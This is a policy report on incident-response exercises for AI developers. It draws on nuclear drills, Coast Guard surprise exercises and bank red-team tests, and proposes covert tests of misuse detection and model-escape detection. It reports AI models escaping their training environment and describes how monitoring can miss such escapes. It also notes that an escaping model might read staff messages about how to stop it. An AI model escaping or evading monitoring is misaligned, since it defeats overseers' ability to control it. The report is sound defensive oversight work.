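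None of these provisions requires a company to practise reporting, but SB 53 can make a voluntary promise to do so binding. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and must then comply with it. If the framework included a yearly exercise, the company would have a legal duty to hold one. It could remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. New York's law is similar, with penalties of up to a million dollars for a first violation and three million for later ones. OpenAI dropped its yearly minimum from an earlier voluntary policy, and Anthropic dropped its promise of exercises from another. It would be harder for a company to quietly drop a promise from a framework required by these laws.

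A company can avoid the risk by promising nothing, so a law would have to create the duty itself and be specific enough that an hour-long discussion among managers did not satisfy it. The law could require at least one functional exercise a year, on a date the responders don't know in advance. The exercise would start from a signal in the company's own monitoring and continue until somebody has written to the right authority and the victim. The requirement should cover both misuse and model escape. Smaller developers could reasonably have a lighter duty, since a company with one person on call cannot spare a control team.

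The exercise would also need outside observers, because otherwise the company would grade its own test. Observers need to see the planted signal, the alerts, the internal messages and the times, and should be able to interview staff afterwards. Companies will worry about revealing trade secrets and customers' conversations. Simulated accounts reduce the exposure of conversations, but observers will still see some of the real queue, so the law would need to bind them to confidentiality. It should also let them report directly to the regulator if the company ends the exercise early or gives the responders hints.

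The authorities would have to take part too. Staff who file an invented report through the real channel might mislead officials, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services could avoid this by providing a test address, with a duty officer who knows that exercises take place and replies as usual. New York's law requires large developers to name three contacts who can answer the regulator's questions. With little effort, an official could test whether the regulator can reach developers by calling these contacts late on a Saturday and recording who answers.

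After the exercise, the company should have to send the regulator an after-action report within a fixed period, perhaps 30 days. The report should give the time of each step, every failure, the planned repair for each failure, and who is responsible for that repair. The company would report again once it had made the repairs, and the next exercise would retest one of the earlier failures. A shorter public version could give the date, the kind of scenario, and whether staff sent the notices on time.

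A channel for the confidential version already exists for some exercises. Under SB 53, large developers send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state must keep them from wider circulation. The results of an escape exercise would fit well in these summaries. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies put details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because publishing them could help a malicious employee. The same reasoning applies to a list of signals that the night shift missed. Results from exercises about customer misuse would need a different channel, because they don't concern internal use.

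Outside audits could fulfil some of these duties, most obviously those under Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 813 and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Whether any of them would cover an exercise depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework can check for an exercise only if the framework promises one. One who assesses whether controls work could ask for the results of an exercise, and could reasonably object if there were none. But an auditor who reads documents months later cannot replace an observer who was present, because staff may have recorded their decisions but not their hesitations. A company can also leave a voluntary arrangement after a bad result. The same is true of the industry-wide safety pact that lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called for after the breach (KTVU, *Lawmakers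 call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), though companies could agree on a pact sooner than a legislature could pass a law.

### Protecting candid findings

A company that finds serious failures in an exercise creates evidence against itself. The California lawsuit shows what this evidence might look like. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring detected an escape within minutes on 20 September, but that people took another two hours to stop the training run. An after-action report consists largely of timings like these. Lawyers who expected such a report to appear in court would probably advise the company to choose an easy scenario or write down very little.

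The existing protections do not go far enough. SB 53 stops the public from obtaining incident reports under the state's public records law, but this does not by itself prevent a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy. The state may also share the reports with other agencies. In New York, the financial regulator can pass incident reports to the attorney general, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes, and the attorney general is the official who seeks penalties. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's lawyers doubt whether this position will hold in practice, and it is not a promise to ignore what the report contains.

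A law on exercises could instead bar regulators and plaintiffs from using the after-action report, and what staff say to the observers, as evidence against the company. But families suing over a death might then lose the best proof that a company knew its staff would miss a warning. A company could also run an exercise on a weakness it already knew about, then claim that everything concerning the weakness was confidential.

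The protection should therefore cover only what the exercise produced. Courts could still obtain documents that existed beforehand and the facts of any real incident, including one that staff discovered during the exercise. A company would get no protection for failing to hold an exercise or for falsifying the results. The protection for each failure could also expire at the deadline for fixing it. A company that learned in March that nobody answered its emergency telephone at weekends, and promised to fix this by June, could not keep the finding out of court if somebody died in September because a weekend call still went unanswered.

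## Scored emergency drills at nuclear plants and oil facilities

US nuclear plants must hold emergency drills and report a score to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), their federal regulator, for how well their staff made the most important decisions. The Coast Guard can arrive unannounced at oil terminals and tankers and require them to respond to a simulated spill. The nuclear score is the more useful model for AI developers because it assesses separate decisions within an emergency, although an average can obscure poor performance on individual decisions.

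### Three decisions and a clock

The NRC's score, the Drill/Exercise Performance indicator, covers three tasks. Plant staff classify the emergency on a four-level scale, from an unusual event to a general emergency, and notify state and local authorities. If radiation could endanger the public, they also recommend a protective action, such as evacuating an area or telling people to stay indoors. *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013), usually known as NEI 99-02, gives the detailed rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, developed it with the NRC's staff.

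Each point at which staff should do one of these things is called an "opportunity", and evaluators score each one separately. When a simulated accident becomes a general emergency, for example, staff have four opportunities: to classify the emergency, to notify the authorities of its class, to work out a recommendation, and to notify the authorities of the recommendation. Staff succeed at an opportunity only if they act accurately and on time.

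| Decision | The clock starts when | Within 15 minutes, staff must |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Plant readings reach an emergency action level | Declare the right class |
| Recommendation | The necessary data are available | Work out the right protective action |
| Notification | Staff have classified the event or made the recommendation | Make contact with the first state or local agency |

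An emergency action level is a condition, such as a particular radiation reading, that the plant has assigned to a class in advance. The clock for classification therefore starts when the evidence is available, even if nobody has understood it yet. A crew that overlooks a reading for forty minutes has failed, however quickly it acts afterwards. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, late recognition made the notification lag look short. NEI adds that staff may not use the fifteen minutes as a grace period to try to repair the plant and avoid declaring an emergency. Some states have agreed to a longer notification limit, such as an hour, which evaluators then use instead.

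A classification is accurate if it follows the plant's approved emergency plan. For a notification, staff fill in a form with details such as the emergency class, the wind direction, whether radiation is escaping and which areas it may affect. A small error in the wind speed doesn't matter unless it would lead to the wrong recommendation. But staff who forget to mark whether the event is real or a drill fail the whole notification. This strict rule is sensible because an official who can't tell whether the event is real may hesitate to act.

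Several of the scoring rules deal with problems that any incident exercise would have:

- If a controller prompts somebody towards the right decision, evaluators count that opportunity as a failure.
- Staff who misclassify an event fail once. Evaluators do not also penalise them for the later steps that depended on the classification.
- Declaring an emergency when the plant has not reached any action level is a failure too, so staff cannot do well by always raising the alarm.
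- If staff discover too late that an event occurred, evaluators count a failure only if the signs were available to them. Otherwise they leave the event out.
- The plant must decide before a drill which opportunities will count, and cannot remove one because staff did badly. It is expected to remove those where staff had learned too much about the scenario.

### Turning decisions into a percentage

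Each quarter, the plant adds up its opportunities from the previous eight quarters, including any in real emergencies, and calculates

score = 100 × (timely and accurate decisions) / (all opportunities).

A plant that failed 5 of 60 opportunities over those two years would score 55/60, or 91.7 percent. With two more failures, it would score 53/60, or 88.3 percent.

That difference matters because the NRC sorts scores into coloured bands. At 90 percent or above, a plant is Green and corrects its own failures under ordinary inspection. From 70 percent to just under 90 percent, it is White, and the NRC gives the corrections extra oversight. Below 70 percent, it is Yellow, and the NRC becomes involved in the corrections. The scale has no Red band because the NRC prefers inspectors to judge performance that bad. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), in effect since January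 2025, keeps these thresholds.

The plant at 88.3 percent could return to Green by holding more drills. Ten more opportunities without a mistake would bring it to 63/70, or exactly 90 percent, and the NRC assumes that a full-scale drill provides about eight. When the NRC designed the indicator, some of its staff worried that plants would improve their scores this way, and they discussed limiting the number of opportunities. They decided that it was an advantage, because the regulator wants plants to respond to failure by practising more. The argument is good as long as the extra drills are as hard as the ones the plant's staff failed.

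The NRC originally planned a separate score for each of the three tasks. It dropped the idea after estimating that a typical plant with one reactor would have only about 60 opportunities a year: 25 classifications, 25 notifications of the class, 5 recommendations and 5 notifications of a recommendation. (The published calculation counts 96 opportunities from training sessions over two years, but its own assumptions give 48, so the total should be about 52 a year.) The NRC also argued that the tasks depend on the same training, procedures and equipment, so a plant that does badly on one would probably do badly on the others too.

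However, combining the tasks can hide a serious weakness. If the example plant's 60 opportunities had the mix that the NRC expected, five would be recommendations. The plant could be late with all five, succeed at everything else, and still be Green at 91.7 percent. The late recommendations need not make any notifications late, because the clock for a notification starts only once staff have made the recommendation.

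The 90 percent threshold also has a weak statistical basis. The NRC examined inspection reports from 1994 to 1997, assumed that each exercise had contained ten opportunities, and counted every decision as a success unless inspectors had criticised it. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of 96 percent. The NRC then subtracted a "standard deviation" of 9.7 percentage points, which it obtained by taking the square root of the success rate, and rounded the result up to 90. It concedes that this may not be mathematically rigorous. The usual formula would give a standard deviation of about 2.4 points for 60 independent opportunities. The threshold is better understood as a standard that a group of experts from the NRC, the states and the industry considered high but achievable, so an AI regulator would have no reason to copy the number.

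### Criticisms of the nuclear drills

Critics object that the scenarios are too predictable. The NRC rejected a petition from NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, saying that most plants already included "natural or destructive phenomena" in their scenarios. NIRS then asked for examples of exercises involving tornadoes, tsunamis, or ice storms that would block the roads. The NRC's reason leaves open whether staff ever have to recommend an evacuation when the roads are impassable.

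The scoring rules give plants a good deal of freedom in how they stage drills. Plants may reuse a scenario if they keep it reasonably confidential, and someone at the plant may play the official who answers the telephone. The rules are more realistic about crews that depart from the script. When that happens, evaluators must judge the decision by the information available to the crew and record their reasons for the NRC.

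The NRC's own staff also worried that a plant could coach one good team through several "dress rehearsals" and then score only the final performance. They addressed this with a companion indicator that measures the percentage of people in key emergency positions who have taken part in a drill in the past two years. A plant needs 80 percent to be rated Green. If someone's job includes one of the scored decisions, taking part counts only if those decisions also count towards the performance score. This makes it much harder to rely on one team, but still possible, because coaches and evaluators can also get credit for taking part.

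Scores near the ceiling are a more serious problem. The NRC staff paper *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reports that every indicator outside the Green band between 2015 and 2024 involved a plant transient, a disturbance in the running of the reactor. So no plant had a drill score below 90 percent, the bottom of the Green band, in those ten years. Drills that every plant passes can still detect a collapse in performance, but they cannot distinguish an excellent plant from an adequate one.

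The industry's explanation is that plants have improved. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* describes a dramatic improvement in NRC and industry indicators over twenty years. This explanation is plausible, and NRC staff figures support it for plants in general, since the number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. But those events mostly concern equipment and operations, so they are poor evidence of how quickly staff telephone the county. Some of the high drill scores may instead reflect long practice at a familiar kind of test.

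NEI's draft *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023) would count how many times staff missed an objective in eight quarters, instead of calculating a percentage. One miss would be Green and two would be Yellow. A plant could no longer dilute a failure with easy successes. But every extra drill would be another chance to fail, so a plant with one miss would have a reason to stop practising.

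The third criticism is that plants mark their own drills. The NRC can reply that its inspectors attend the large exercise that each plant holds every two years. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), in force since July, gives them 80 to 85 hours to assess the exercise and the plant's critique of it. Guidance from May (NRC, 2026) explains how to rate the seriousness of a faulty critique, or of a weakness that the plant has failed to correct. This is a sensible division of labour, because the plant looks for mistakes and the inspectors check whether it has missed any.

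But the NRC is reducing these checks. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved evaluating drills every two years instead of every year. The staff also recommended ending the separate inspection that verifies the indicators and moving its important parts into other inspections. The NRC expects to spend 38 percent fewer hours on baseline inspections overall. The indicators remain in place for now. The staff dropped a plan to replace them all and intended to review them individually from January 2026.

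The NRC justifies the reductions partly by citing plants' strong emergency preparedness. This reasoning could be circular, because if plants marked themselves generously, their high scores would lead to fewer inspections, which would make the generosity harder to discover. The NRC does have some independent evidence. When its inspectors checked the indicators, they found few violations, and very few that moved a plant into a different band. That is reassuring about past scores, but the evidence will weaken if inspectors check less often.

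### Surprise exercises for oil spills

Local Coast Guard commanders, called Captains of the Port, choose an operator and start an exercise without notice. They can test tankers, other vessels that must have an oil spill plan, and facilities that transfer oil to and from ships. Operators must take part. ECM's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises (GIUE)* (2012), an alert for shipping clients, quotes the tanker regulation, under which the exercises evaluate notifications and the deployment of equipment.

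The U.S. Coast Guard's *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY26* (2026) sets an exercise quota for each of 41 local commands, for a total of about 140 a year. Most commands must hold four, ideally one each quarter to test operators in every season. Commands with more than twelve facilities choose the ones that pose the most risk. Smaller commands rotate through theirs, so some managers can probably guess when their turn is coming.

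The scenario is a small spill of a likely kind. For most types of oil, a facility must have a floating barrier in place within one hour, and skimmers (which remove oil from the water) and temporary storage within two. Staff must deploy the equipment, not just bring it to the dock. The officer may allow extra time for the conditions that day, since the time limits come from rules about what operators must plan for and are not strict performance standards.

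Operators normally receive a letter with the results within ten working days. If they pass, the exercise counts towards the ones they are required to hold. If they fail, the Coast Guard can test them again, but a repeat in the same fiscal year does not count towards the local command's quota. This prevents an officer from filling the quota by testing one poor performer four times. It also makes retesting extra work, which a busy command may be tempted to put off.

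The Coast Guard does not appear to publish a pass rate. *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercise (GIUE) Program Requirements for FY19* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2018) states that the Coast Guard told the Department of Homeland Security how many exercises were conducted and how many were successfully completed, but it does not give the figures. It is therefore hard to tell whether operators find these exercises difficult or have improved since the Coast Guard revived the programme in 2015. BSEE, which regulates offshore drilling, has been somewhat more open about its own surprise exercises, and published the lessons from two years of them in *Government Initiated Unannounced Exercises* (2020).

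In 2018, the Coast Guard told its officers not to test responses to oils that sink, which are harder to clean up, until it had written a policy for them. The 2026 rules include these oils. A new programme for AI companies might also reasonably begin with easier cases, but passing them would be poor evidence that a company could handle harder ones.

### What AI developers could adopt

The most useful idea is to score each decision separately. An AI company that missed an alert, or noticed it and told nobody, would receive a different result from one that told the right people too late. Companies could also adopt the rules about prompting and about choosing the scored decisions in advance, since neither depends on anything specific to nuclear power. They could also count a missed first step as one failure, provided that evaluators record the later steps as untested, not as successes.

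Combining the decisions into one percentage would be a mistake. The NRC does so because the tasks depend on the same training and procedures, but that reason is much weaker at an AI company, where an overnight reviewer, a senior manager and a lawyer may each make one of the decisions. In the British Columbia case, some of OpenAI's reviewers disagreed with its leaders. A company that recognised fifty planted cases but wrongly withheld all five of the warnings it should have sent would still score 50/55, or 90.9 percent. Evaluators should report the results for each type of decision, even when the numbers are small, and leave how much confidence they deserve to a separate analysis.

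The rule about missing signs would also have to change. It is fair not to blame a control-room crew for an event its instruments did not show. But at an AI company, a missing alert may be the main failure, as it was when hackers launched the campaign that Anthropic later discovered. If monitoring misses planted activity, the evaluators should count this against the company, but not against the reviewer on duty.

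Accuracy is harder to define for AI developers. A nuclear crew can compare a reading with an emergency action level in an approved plan, but AI developers have no agreed emergency classes, so evaluators would have to rely on the judgement of outside specialists. The nuclear time limits do not transfer well either. Fifteen minutes might be reasonable for stopping a test after a clear escape, but it would be reckless to demand that staff decide that quickly whether to report a person to the police.

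Staff at a nuclear plant also know whom to call, because the same state and local agencies are always responsible for the surrounding area. They can practise with one form and one list of numbers. An AI company may have to reach a police force in a small Canadian town one week and an Australian government agency the next, so finding the right recipient should be one of the scored decisions. Even among nuclear plants, notification forms vary, and NEI (2018) complained that evaluators had to check entries on some sites' forms that other sites' forms lacked. A regulator comparing AI companies would need to specify the same minimum content for all their notifications.

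An AI regulator could follow the Coast Guard in choosing the day of an exercise and requiring staff to carry out the response instead of describing it. Drafting a warning without sending it is much like leaving a spill barrier on the dock. A developer that fails an exercise should also have to do another. But the Coast Guard's exercises don't test whether staff would notice a spill, because an officer begins by telling the operator that one has happened.

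## Covert tests of banks' defences

Financial regulators test whether a bank's staff would notice an attack. In threat-led penetration testing, hired testers attack a bank's live systems as a real attacker would, without the defenders' knowledge. The UK's financial regulators have run a programme of these tests, CBEST, since 2014. In the European Union, authorities can adopt TIBER-EU, a common framework published by the European Central Bank (ECB). These tests are probably the best existing model for checking whether an AI developer would detect an incident, but they show much less about whether a warning would reach anyone outside the company.

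Under Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), large EU banks classed as "significant institutions" must undergo a test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The binding rules are in DORA and a technical standard, Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, rather than in TIBER-EU, as Khalil points out in *TIBER-EU Explained*. But the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) includes DORA's testing requirements, so a bank that follows the framework will comply with them if it also meets the formal conditions set by its own authority.

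CBEST tests have no fixed schedule. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a test takes place when regulators request one as part of their supervision, when a firm asks for one and regulators agree, or after an incident, to check the repairs. Tests after incidents would also suit AI developers. At OpenAI, for example, a test could check whether the monitoring that the company has improved since the Hugging Face breach pages someone in time, and how that person responds.

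### The control team

Only a control team inside the bank knows about the test. The team needs enough authority to make decisions about risk, and it must include people at the top of the bank's incident escalation chain, because a defender who discovers the testers will report them upwards and the report must reach someone who knows about the test before anyone calls the police. The ECB requires procedures to prevent or contain steps that would be mandatory in a real attack, such as contacting law enforcement.

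The control team must also be able to learn what the defenders have detected, preferably without asking questions that reveal the test. In CBEST, the equivalent group usually includes only one expert for each system under test. Everyone involved refers to the bank by a code name.

A security chief who wants a good result has a reason to warn staff about the test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* therefore tells testers to inform the regulator if they suspect that a firm has tipped off its security staff, excluded vulnerable systems, or pressed them for a favourable report. This rule is useful, but the bank hires and pays the testers, so some may hesitate to report it. TIBER-EU adds an official, called the test manager, who follows the test and can refuse to recognise it if someone has compromised its secrecy.

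### One test from scope to attestation

A TIBER-EU test begins when the authority notifies the bank, which then has up to six months to prepare. The bank lists its critical functions, normally no more than ten, and the computer systems that support them. For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one "flag", a goal for the testers, such as showing that they could have altered the system's data. The bank's management body should approve the scope, and the authority must validate it.

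An outside company then spends about four to six weeks on threat intelligence. It studies who might want to attack the bank and what they could find out about it, and writes possible scenarios. The control team's leader chooses at least three, which together must cover threats to the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One can involve a kind of attack that nobody has yet seen, so that the test isn't limited to past attacks.

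The testers take two or three weeks to write a plan. They then have at least twelve weeks for active testing, with weekly progress meetings. Real attackers may have months to prepare and no legal limits. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, which must be recorded in the final report. The bank then gets credit for keeping the testers out, but also learns what an intruder could have done inside.

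The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage to a system, and can suspend it if somebody discovers a genuine intruder. The testers' contracts should forbid them to bribe or threaten employees, or to deliberately interrupt a critical function. In CBEST, testers may be allowed to reach a position from which they could launch a destructive attack, but must stop there.

If a defender clearly detects the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, testers and defenders can work together openly, and the time they spend doing so still counts towards the twelve-week minimum.

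After the active phase, the control team tells the defenders what has happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders then write their own, matching what they saw and did against the testers' actions. Within ten weeks of the end of testing, both groups meet for a replay, where they go through the attack step by step. They may find, for example, that a warning appeared on the ninth day and someone dismissed it for a reason that seemed sensible.

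The replay leads into "purple teaming", in which the attackers (the red team) and the defenders (the blue team) explore alternatives that the test did not cover. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS* notes that the revised framework made purple teaming mandatory. In CBEST, the testers also assess how well the firm detects and responds to attacks, partly by interviewing its security staff. The firm cannot vet this assessment before the regulator sees it.

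The bank then writes a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the root cause, the repair, the expected completion date, who is responsible, and the risk of leaving it unrepaired. Once the authority has approved the plan and a summary of the test, it issues an attestation that the test followed the framework. The attestation lists the dates, the functions tested and the length of the active phase, and allows authorities in other countries to accept the test. It is not a judgement of how well the bank defended itself, and neither TIBER-EU nor CBEST has a pass mark.

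| Stage | TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Up to 6 months | About 6 weeks |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Planning the attack | About 2 to 3 weeks | Included below |
| Active testing | At least 12 weeks | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
| Closure | Up to 18 weeks, plus the authority's assessment of the reports | About 4 weeks |
| Tracking of repairs | The authority may follow up | 6 to 12 months, or longer |

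A TIBER-EU test that used all the time allowed for preparation and closure would take at least fourteen months. CBEST's phases add up to 34 weeks, but the Bank of England reports that the average project takes nine to twelve months.

### What regulators have published

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. It counts 469 successful tactics by the testers, or about 36 per test. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts failed or how many of the successes the defenders noticed. The regulators do not say how long detection took or how many firms detected the testers at all.

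Some firms had tuned their monitoring poorly and were less able to detect an attack in its early stages. Some also had trouble detecting data leaving their systems, or malicious activity that resembled legitimate traffic. An AI developer has a similar problem when a dangerous user's requests look like ordinary work.

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) reports that some firms detected the testers but could not contain them. Another common weakness was a lack of suitable communication channels during the response, which can allow an intruder to watch the defenders coordinate. A model escape could create the same problem if the model can read staff messages about how to stop it.

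The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023) also records successes. Some firms removed the attackers before they could affect important services, and some staff promptly reported the testers' deceptive emails. Others lacked specialists for complex responses, did not keep their logs long enough, or had escalation systems that were too easy to access. All these findings concern events inside the firm. The reports do not cover whether anyone tried to warn customers or the police, which is unsurprising because the control team has to contain such messages.

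Poor monitoring appears in all three reports. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes Carl Hunt, a consultant, as saying that many of the issues have lasted for years. His concern is fair, but it does not show that the tests fail to improve the banks that take them, because the group of firms probably changes from year to year and testers look for whatever weaknesses remain. To find out whether the tests help, the regulators would have to compare the results of firms they had tested twice.

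### Secrecy about individual firms

The regulators publish these findings without naming the firms. Before 2023, they shared the results only with the firms that took part, according to Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023).

The best reason for secrecy is that repairs can take a year, and criminals could use a list of a bank's weaknesses in the meantime. The ECB warns that detailed findings "may cause great risks in the wrong hands". Publicity could also make the tests worse, because a bank that expected newspapers to report its result would have more reason to choose easy targets or put pressure on the testers.

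On the other hand, customers cannot tell which banks are careless, and outsiders cannot check whether the regulator insists on repairs. A bank that fails to fix a weakness between two tests faces no public embarrassment. These objections support publishing more statistics, but not technical details. For example, the median time that 13 firms took to notice the testers would not identify any firm and would be of little use to an attacker.

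Anonymity would be harder to preserve among AI developers. If a regulator tested four large developers, readers could often guess which company a finding described, and each company could learn about the others by subtracting its own result. The regulator could combine several years of results, but by then many of them would be out of date. It could instead publish an attestation for each company, with the date and type of test and whether the company had made its repairs on time. The regulator would need to state clearly that an attestation did not mean the company had passed the test.

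### A covert test at an AI developer

An AI developer could test whether it detects misuse by authorising testers to open ordinary-looking customer accounts and hold conversations scripted by specialists. The company's filters and reviewers would handle these accounts like any others. To test whether the developer detects a model escape, the testers could add entries to internal logs that resemble traces of an agent acting outside its permitted environment. This would show whether the monitoring flags the entries and whether an engineer acts on the alert, but not whether a real escape would leave such traces, because the testers would have supplied them.

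Both tests should last for weeks. OpenAI took nine days to recognise an escape in the Hugging Face breach. A one-day exercise could not distinguish a company that takes that long from one that would never notice, but a twelve-week test could. The longer test need not occupy many people throughout, since staff can do their normal work while a planted account sits in the system.

If nobody notices the planted activity by an agreed date, the control team could borrow the idea of a leg-up and put an alert into a reviewer's queue. The evaluators would record that monitoring had missed the activity, then observe the rest of the response. Without this step, a company that missed the activity would learn nothing about how it escalates alerts.

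The control team would have to differ from a bank's. If OpenAI's leaders had been on the control team in a test resembling the British Columbia case, the test could not have examined their decision about calling the police. An AI developer should therefore keep at least some of its usual decision-makers off the team. The team could consist of a board member, an outside referee, and the employee who sends referrals to the police. That employee could hold back the referral after the leaders had approved it.

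The replay may be even more useful to AI developers than to banks, because so much depends on judgement. If staff had let a suspicious run continue, as OpenAI's did on 27 June, the testers could ask why while staff still remembered their reasons. The reviewers could also explain why a planted conversation seemed harmless, and might sometimes convince the testers that it was badly written. Staff will be more candid if the company has promised not to discipline anyone for missing a planted case.

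### Hazards of testing in secret

The most serious danger in a misuse test is a real report to the police. Holding back official referrals does not prevent this, because a reviewer who thinks children are in danger may reasonably telephone the police herself, especially if her managers have refused to. The control team should therefore tell a contact at the relevant police force about the test and make sure the contact can confirm at any hour that the case is invented. The testers should also use invented people and places, so that a mistake does not send armed officers to somebody's home.

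A test can also produce harmful content, such as weapon instructions if a tester asks for them and the model's safeguards fail. The testers can largely avoid this by writing conversations that reveal a user's intentions without requesting dangerous information. They can also agree on a point at which they must stop, as CBEST's testers stop before a destructive attack. Some material may be illegal to produce even for a test, so a lawyer should approve the scripts. The company should keep the conversations out of its training data and limit how much graphic material its reviewers have to read.

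A simulated escape can disrupt legitimate work. At OpenAI, for example, responders have to pause an activity unless they can quickly show that an alert is false, so a convincing test might stop an expensive training run. The control team should choose a run that the company can afford to pause and let the responders pause it, because their willingness to do so is one of the main things the test needs to measure. False log entries could also mislead people investigating a later incident, so the control team should keep a complete list of the entries and remove or label them after the replay.

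Staff who have been through a covert test may also mistake the next real alert for a drill. This is more likely when real alerts are rare. Suppose a company has two real escapes a year that trigger its most severe alert. With one covert test every three years, one in seven of these alerts would be a test. With two tests a year, half would be. With a test every month, six in seven would be, and a tired responder who assumed an alert was a drill would usually be right.

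Covert escape tests should therefore be infrequent, perhaps once a year, with announced exercises in between. Misuse tests can be more frequent, since a few planted accounts would hardly stand out among thousands of real alerts. In both cases, staff should have to treat every alert as real until the control team says otherwise. The control team should refuse to answer if someone asks whether an alert is a test. If it answered only during tests, its silence would reveal that an incident was real, and if it always answered, staff would learn to ask before acting.

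The control team can also mistake a real incident for its own test. A real user may threaten a school in the same week that an invented user does, or an agent may escape while the logs contain planted traces of an escape. If a member of the control team then tells the responders to stand down, the test will have caused a real incident to go unhandled. Before the team calls off any response, two members should check the account or log entry against the list of planted items and agree that it matches. If they cannot find it, they should suspend the test and let the response continue.

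## How the cases compare, and one exercise worked through

No single existing exercise gives an AI developer a model for testing its whole response, from the first sign of trouble to a warning that someone outside can act on. The existing exercises either omit some steps or make them easier than they would be in a real incident.

| Exercise | Who knows in advance | Live systems | Steps tested | Who judges | What the public sees |
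|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI tabletops | All participants | No | Sharing information and coordinating a response | No evaluation reported | Press accounts, and a later playbook |
| RAND's tabletops | Participants know the date but not the scenario | No | Officials' decisions once they know of a crisis | RAND summarises the discussion without scoring it | Reports on the exercises |
| Nuclear drills | Staff usually know the date but not the scenario | Real staff and telephones, simulated plant readings | Detection, classification, recommendation and notification | The plant, with checks by NRC inspectors | Dates of the large exercises, and scores |
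| Coast Guard surprise exercises | Only the Coast Guard | Real equipment, imaginary oil | Notification and containment | The Coast Guard | Some individual results, but no pass rate |
| Bank tests | The control team, the testers and the authority | Yes | Detection, escalation and containment | Testers and defenders, while the authority confirms that the test followed the rules | Anonymous findings in the UK |

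Nuclear drills cover the most steps. The NRC's list of what a scenario should test starts with detecting an accident and includes notifying responders inside and outside the plant. But staff can prepare for the large exercises, because the NRC publishes the dates in its *Emergency Exercise Schedule*. The Coast Guard keeps its dates secret and sometimes announces how an operator did. In May 2024, the U.S. Coast Guard (2024) reported that Supreme Petroleum, a company in Guam, had performed satisfactorily in a surprise drill eight days earlier. A pass is less awkward to announce than a failure, so a few such announcements are weak evidence of how operators perform in general.

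The main trade-off is that more realistic exercises take more time and effort and carry more risk. RAND's tabletop exercises last two hours, need no preparation from their ten to sixteen players, and cannot damage anything. This made it easy to run the same scenario four times with different people. A covert test of a bank takes far longer and carries some risk to live systems, but the defenders behave as they would in a real attack.

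Some kinds of realism cause little disruption, however, such as hiding the date of an exercise or planting a few invented accounts among thousands of real ones. Letting a company's engineers believe for a whole weekend that its agents are attacking someone is much more disruptive. The exercise below therefore has two parts. Part A tests the response to a dangerous user, and the staff do not know that the user is invented. Part B tests the response to a model escape, and the control team tells the staff that it is an exercise once the staff have decided whether to stop the agents.

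### People, nights and the receiving desk

Both parts need a control team of a board member, an outside referee and the employee who normally sends reports to the authorities. Outside writers prepare the cases, and evaluators record what happens. The responders are everyone who would handle a real case, including the company's leaders.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes exercises partly to clarify who has the authority to make disruptive decisions. Before the exercise, the evaluators should therefore list who may close an account, pause a run or send a report at each hour of the week under the company's plan. They can then compare the plan with what people do. If the plan gives a manager the authority to pause a run at night, but the engineer on call does it because the manager's phone is off, the exercise has revealed a flaw in the plan, even though the engineer acted well.

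Independent evaluators may be hard to find because many people who understand training runs work for AI companies. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* faces a similar problem with the expert groups that would receive companies' incident reports. The paper proposes including some of the companies' technical staff, who would have to step aside in certain cases. Evaluators could work under a similar rule, but an engineer from a competitor would still see much that the company being tested wants to keep secret. Former employees and government testers may be easier to agree on.

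The exercise also has to cover nights and weekends. Office hours from Monday to Friday fill only 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If the organisers plant eighteen accounts at random times, they can expect about fourteen to appear outside office hours.

At some companies, the person on duty at those times may be a contractor, who may not have access to the channels that employees use to report a problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where the reporting channel is an internal chat platform, which people without an account can't use. One director of the contracting firm should know about the exercise, but the shift supervisors should not. The company should also promise not to ask the firm to replace anyone who misses a planted case, because contractors who fear being replaced may report everything.

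Finally, somebody has to receive the reports. In Part A, the invented user lives in a real city and is angry with an invented employer there. The city's police have agreed to run a receiving desk. An invented city would be safer, but staff who looked up its police force would discover that the case was a test. In Part B, reports go to a test address at California's Office of Emergency Services. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes eventually sending such reports to a federal clearinghouse, but acknowledges that neither agency it suggests has a mandate to require them.

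The officer at the desk should write down what she would do next and what information is missing, then reply as she would to a real report. That way, the exercise tests the authority as well as the company.

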